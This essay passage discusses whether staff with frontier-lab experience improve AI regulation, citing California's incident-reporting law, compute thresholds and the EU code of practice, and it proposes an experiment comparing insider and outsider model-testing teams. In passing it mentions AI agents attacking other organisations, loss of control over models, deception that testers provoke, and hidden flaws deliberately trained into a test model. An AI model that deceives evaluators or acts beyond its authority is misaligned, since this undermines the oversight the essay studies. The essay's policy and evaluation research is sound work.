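### Three AI rules and the people who wrote them

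California's frontier-model law, Senate Bill 53, is one of the few AI laws with a fairly clear history, because the state based it on the recommendations of Governor Newsom's expert group. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a former California Supreme Court justice. Li had worked for Google and Chayes for Microsoft, but both left before today's frontier models existed.

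California's law, like the later Illinois one, requires developers to report loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. After AI agents attacked other organisations without hurting anyone, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the duty. In doing so, he came close to officially admitting that the original definition was too narrow.

Somebody who had run agents inside a developer might well have foreseen the problem. She would have known that agents do unexpected things in tests long before anybody gets hurt, and that regulators most need to hear about these near misses. But aviation regulators have collected reports of near misses for decades, and an official from that field could have suggested the same thing without having worked in AI. The drafters may also have understood the point and kept the threshold high anyway, to spare companies paperwork or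 get the bill passed, in which case more expertise would have made no difference.

The exception for deception that testers provoke on purpose is good technical drafting. Whoever suggested it knew how evaluations work, but an outside tester would have known that just as well as a company employee.

The second case is the computing threshold that determines which models a rule covers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Illinois law of 2026 uses the same number but also counts later rounds of training, which the order did not mention. This looks like a technical correction, because developers had begun to get large improvements from training after the main run, and a threshold that ignored it could have missed some very capable models.

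Frontier experience might have helped here. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The model depended heavily on training done after the main run, and it also did better when given more computing power to answer a question. Some OpenAI staff were presumably working on such methods while the White House was drafting its order. A recent employee could have advised officials not to rely on the size of the main training run alone, but would have had to do so without revealing the company's plans.

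Even the corrected limit ignores the computing power a model uses once it is running. Legislators have a reason to accept that, because a company can add up its training operations before release, but nobody can predict how much computing power customers will use later. The 2023 order described its number as provisional and told the Commerce Department to update it, so its drafters seem to have known the measure was rough. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 for reasons unrelated to its technical accuracy.

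The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models would be a better case to study. Independent experts wrote it, developers and many others commented, and the Commission published three drafts before the final version of July 2025. A researcher could trace each technical change between drafts, identify who had asked for it, and see whether commenters who had worked on frontier models corrected more errors than other commenters did. She would also have to record which of their changes only reduced the burden on companies. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

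These cases give only weak support to either side. In one, someone with recent inside knowledge might have improved a definition. In the other, the gap may have been due as much to politics as to ignorance. In both, we know which mistakes the drafters made but not which ones their advisers prevented.

### A study that could settle part of the argument

An experiment could fairly easily answer the question about testing. A government institute could recruit 32 two-person teams. Half the teams would include someone who had trained, tested or safeguarded a leading model at a developer within the past three years. The other half would have equally strong research records but no such experience. All the teams would test the same unreleased model for two weeks, with the same computing power and without being told whose model it was.

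A random half of the teams in each group would also get the developer's guide to running the model. This would help separate the effect of experience from the effect of access to the developer's information. If outsiders with the guide did as well as insiders without it, a government could get much of the benefit of hiring insiders by demanding better documentation from developers.

To score the teams fairly, the organisers need a list of the abilities and flaws that could be found in the model. A developer could train some hidden ones into the model in advance. The organisers would add any that a team discovered or that came to light in the following year. Scorers would not know who had written each report.

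The organisers should publish the scoring rules before the tests begin. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared three ways of judging the same AI agents: a benchmark's own scoring, verdicts from language models, and checks on the moment when an agent commits to an action. In one case, about a customer's cancellation, each method led to a different conclusion. Researchers who chose their method after seeing the results could therefore pick the one that gave the answer they wanted.

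Every team should also use the same testing software, because otherwise the experiment might compare software instead of people. Small differences in method mattered a lot in the first joint exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which, according to NIST, members ran on two separate platforms.

With 16 teams in each group, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a large difference of one standard deviation (a measure of how much teams' scores usually vary). Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many teams, or about 64 in each group. Few governments could find 64 recent insiders who were free to take part. A null result from the smaller experiment would rule out a large advantage for former insiders but not a moderate one.

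The testing would take 64 people two weeks, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Paying for it would use a very small share of AISI's budget of about £66 million a year. Persuading a developer to supply the model would be harder, since the results might embarrass the company.

Loyalty and the hope of a job need a different test, because people can't favour a developer if they don't know whose model they are examining. The organisers could give every participant the same set of real but unpublished test results, attach a developer's name chosen at random, and ask how serious the risk is and what the developer should do about it. Former employees who gave a milder verdict when they saw their old company's name would be showing loyalty. Participants who hoped to work for a developer might also judge it more mildly. The organisers would have to hide the purpose of the exercise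 until it was over, since people behave better when they know what is being tested.

Neither experiment would show whether former insiders make better policy. To test this, the organisers could give experienced officials one of the teams' reports each and ask them to make a decision based on it, such as whether to warn hospitals or require another safeguard. A year later, a panel could judge the decisions against what had happened since. If the most accurate reports led to the best decisions, the case for technical skill would be much stronger. If officials made better decisions with slightly less accurate reports that they could understand, a government would have a reason to make its next hire someone who can write clearly.

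Institutes could try some of this in the testing they already do. In the network's third joint exercise, which tested AI agents, three members ran the cyber security tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). In the next exercise, they could record each tester's background alongside the scores. An institute could also randomly assign models to its own testers, where their skills allow, and record which companies they had worked for and which they later joined. The patent office's records of this kind eventually let researchers find out how its examiners had behaved, even though the office never planned an experiment.
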